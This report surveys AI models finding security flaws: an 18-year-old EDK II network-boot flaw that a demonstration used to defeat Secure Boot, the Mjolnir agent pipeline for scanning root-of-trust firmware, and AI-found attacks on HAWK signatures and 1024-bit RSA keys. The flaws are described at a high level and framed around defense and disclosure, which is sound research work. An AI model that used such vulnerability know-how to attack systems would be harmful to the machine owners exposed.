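The best public example of AI finding a flaw near the hardware is in EDK II, open-source code that most hardware makers use to build the firmware that runs first when a computer switches on. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that models at the two companies independently found the same critical flaw. Full details became public only on 30 November.

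The flaw, CVE-2026-97631, is in the part of EDK II that lets a machine load its operating system over a network, as companies often do when they set up many servers at once. An attacker who can reach the machine during that brief loading step can stop it from starting, without a password. One who also knows the machine's exact firmware version may be able to take control before the operating system loads. TianoCore, the project that maintains EDK II, confirmed the flaw and rated it 9.5 out of 10 for severity, slightly higher than the PHP flaws.

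Google's firmware security team found it in May with a system built on the company's Gemini models. The system compares possible flaws, discards duplicates and checks whether an attacker could reach each one before an engineer looks at it. The team then built a demonstration that defeated Secure Boot, the check that should stop a computer from starting unapproved software. With the check still switched on, the test machine "booted an unsigned OS image without complaint", according to Dan Holmes-Mitra, one of the engineers.

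Anthropic's model found the flaw in early September from the code alone, without crash reports. It also wrote a fix, versions of it for older releases, tests, and rules for detecting attacks. Anthropic's researchers checked all this before sending the fix to the maintainers.

The 18 years are limited evidence that the flaw was hard to find. The faulty package had had no designated maintainer since mid-2023, and in February TianoCore had put it at the top of its list of neglected packages. AI may have done well here partly because it will read code that nobody wants to maintain. But people had examined this code and missed the flaw. In January 2024, nine other flaws in the same package, known as PixieFail, were disclosed.

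The fix went into the EDK II source code on 15 October, and the server maker HPE has corrected firmware dated 11 to 13 November, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026). But every manufacturer has to build the fix into its own firmware, model by model, and then each owner has to install it. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that this could take months.

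If Altman counts firmware as hardware, this flaw fits his description well. Many defenders trust the start-up process, and few organisations have a plan for an attacker who takes control before their security software is running. But the attacker generally has to be on the right network at the right moment, so the flaw is more useful to someone already inside a data centre than to a stranger on the internet. OpenAI's models are also not reported to have helped find it.

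AI played a smaller role in an earlier case. Google and Intel spent five months examining TDX, an Intel technology that isolates cloud customers' virtual machines from one another and from the cloud company. Network World (2026) reported in February that they found five vulnerabilities and 35 lesser weaknesses through manual review, purpose-built tools and "AI-assisted code analysis". Intel confirmed the flaws in an advisory it rated high-severity, and SecurityWeek's *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (2026) noted that one of them could lead to full compromise.

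TDX depends on the processor, but the AI was analysing code, so this case belongs with firmware. Nobody has published how many of the five flaws, if any, the AI found, or whether people would have found them anyway.

### Tests on security chips and chip designs

In the largest published test, MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (*Mjolnir*, November 2026) used AI agents to search the code of three open-source roots of trust. A root of trust is a small chip, or part of a larger one, that checks the rest of a computer's software at startup. Two of the projects, Caliptra and OpenTitan, supply chips for data centres and Chromebooks. Four of the five researchers did the work while at Google.

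Bugs are harder to find in this kind of code than in a web browser's. Many mistakes cause no crash. Caliptra's firmware, for example, once accepted certain commands without checking whether the sender was authorized to give them, and it would have seemed to work normally. Some sensible precautions also look like mistakes. OpenTitan stores "true" and "false" as two odd-looking numbers instead of 1 and 0 so that a single flipped bit cannot turn one into the other, and a model without that context might report this as an error.

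Mjolnir therefore begins with an agent that studies the project and writes a summary for the others. Separate agents then read one file each and suggest flaws, and a reviewer tries to reject them. Another agent writes a test for each remaining suggestion to show that the flaw exists in the unmodified code. The reviewer then checks that the test result is genuine.

In a blind review, Caliptra's maintainers judged whether the findings on their main firmware were real. All 24 of Mjolnir's findings with Gemini 3.8 Flash were real, compared with 67 to 79 percent for four simpler systems that used the same model. Mjolnir's lowest score among the three models tested was 83 percent. PHP's security team, by contrast, had to deal with a large number of false reports.

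The researchers also tested how many flaws Mjolnir misses. They chose 34 known flaws in Caliptra that the maintainers had fixed after the models' training ended, so that the fixes could not have been in the training data.

| Model | Known flaws found by Mjolnir, of 34 | Found by the best simpler system |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10 | 7 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 17 | 12 |

Even the stronger model missed half the flaws. Some were missed because the reviewing stages were too cautious. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, those stages wrongly rejected 8 of the 18 known flaws that the other agents had found. Results also varied between runs, and of the 25 issues that came up across five runs, 16 appeared in only one. A single clean scan gives defenders little assurance, since an attacker can repeat the search as often as the budget allows.

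Maintainers have confirmed 64 of Mjolnir's findings as new and relevant to security. Of these, 37 are in Caliptra's main firmware, and 27 are spread over five other targets, only one of which is a hardware design. So most of the 64, and possibly all, are firmware flaws. The count includes missing precautions that matter only to an attacker with some further ability, such as physical access to the chip. The researchers ran all their tests on ordinary development machines and attacked no real chips.

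Smaller studies have focused on chip designs. *LLM-Assisted Detection and Repair of Hardware Security Vulnerabilities in Verilog Designs* (2026) includes two cases in which a language model correctly identified the flaw but, even after several attempts, could not write a working repair or a useful test for one. The researchers suspected that the model had too little knowledge of chip design and sometimes produced false information. *SecureRAG-RTL* (2026) is meant to help with the lack of knowledge by giving the model reference material to use as it examines a design.

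TechRadar's August opinion piece, *AI is changing security testing, but not all vulnerabilities are created equal*, argued that hardware flaws still demand specialist expertise, and this evidence gives it some support. Mjolnir works as well as it does because every agent receives a short document that sets out what the chip must protect and from whom. The agents can reuse that document on every later version, though, so specialists may have to write it only once.

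Mjolnir's use before release may be the more useful result for chip buyers. Three of the projects' code repositories now run it on proposed changes, and it scanned more than 800 changes in four months. Security Boulevard's *Cybersecurity Must Prepare for AI Driven Hardware Exploitation* (2026), which urged chip companies in May to prepare for AI that attacks hardware, pointed out that a new processor can take several years to reach the market. During those years, an agent can catch errors while engineers can still fix them by editing a file.

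### HAWK and 1024-bit RSA

Two AI results in cryptography are relevant to Altman's broader point that models will find attacks that defenders don't plan for, though both concern mathematics, not hardware.

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which reported that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US digital signature standard. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, and the model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing to find it. A digital signature proves who sent a message or program and that nobody has altered it since. HAWK's designers meant it to stay secure even against future quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review.

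Cryptographers measure a key's strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of steps an attack needs. Breaking a key with a strength of 128 bits takes about 2<sup>128</sup> steps. Halving the strength to 64 bits reduces that to about 2<sup>64</sup>, which is about 18 billion billion times fewer.

HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), which is strong evidence that the flaw was real. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no user was at risk. The episode resembles engineers catching a design error before a chip is manufactured.

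The HAWK attack is the best evidence for Altman's broader point. The experts who reviewed HAWK were looking for this kind of weakness, but a model with one human partner found it in less than three days of work. The threat model had included the possibility of an attack, but after two years of failed attempts, people had good reason to think nobody would find one soon.

The RSA result is less surprising, because RSA is a much older method of encryption and signing, and experts have advised against its legacy 1024-bit keys for years. In early November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in such keys within weeks, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026). One gets past older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns breaking keys in bulk.

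Organisations that followed the standard advice replaced these keys long ago. Others have probably kept them, reasoning that breaking even one would cost far more than their secrets are worth, but an attack on many keys at once undermines that reasoning. This is an example of AI making a known weakness cheaper to exploit rather than finding a new one. Its relevance to hardware is small: some old devices may be unable to use longer keys, and their owners would have to replace them.

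Neither cryptography result is much evidence about whether AI can find silicon flaws. The mathematics of HAWK and RSA is public, and a model can check an idea by calculation, whereas most processor designs are secret. The results do show that models can beat expert expectations when they have all the information they need, which chipmakers' own engineers could give them for processors.

### Flaws that nobody can name yet

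The EDK II case also shows that we can conclude little from a lack of public reports. Google's team knew about the flaw in May. Outsiders learned of it on 22 October, about five months later, and did not learn until late November that AI had found it. Arteris reported in mid-2026 that Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber had found no flaws in start-up firmware. That may well have been right about those two models, but Google probably already knew of such a flaw, found by Gemini, and could not mention it.

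TianoCore happened to publish its advisory on the EDK II flaw on the date that press reports give for Altman's interview. Someone could have read about the flaw that day without knowing it was an example of what he was describing.

Delays of this length are normal for flaws in chips and firmware. Meltdown and Spectre stayed secret for seven months. A researcher at the security company Eclypsium reported another flaw in start-up firmware. Sarvepalli's (2026) entry in a public vulnerability database shows that manufacturers were notified of it on 8 April and that their details were updated on 8 September. Many companies build products on the same chip or firmware, and all of them need time to prepare.

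Credits can mislead even after a flaw is public. The headline of Abdullahi (2026), *Anthropic AI Uncovers Critical Server Firmware Bug Missed for 18 Years*, names only Anthropic, although Google's team had found the flaw about four months earlier. In manufacturers' bulletins, a phrase like AMD's "Internally found" could cover discovery by an engineer or by an AI model. Some AI-discovered silicon flaws could already be in those bulletins, credited to a person or to no one.

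OpenAI or a rival may know of silicon flaws it cannot discuss, but that possibility is not evidence that it does.

The lack of any announcement is modest evidence against the idea that the models of early 2026 were finding major silicon flaws in large numbers, and that evidence gets stronger as time passes. Intel got access to Mythos in April. If its exploratory work had found something as serious as Spectre in the first few weeks, and disclosure had taken as long as Spectre's did, the public would have heard by about the end of November. AI companies also have a strong incentive to publicise such a find as soon as they are allowed to, because it would be very good advertising.

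The lack of public examples is almost no evidence that the newer models can't find hardware flaws. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and a processor flaw that someone found with it that month could easily stay secret until the spring of 2027.
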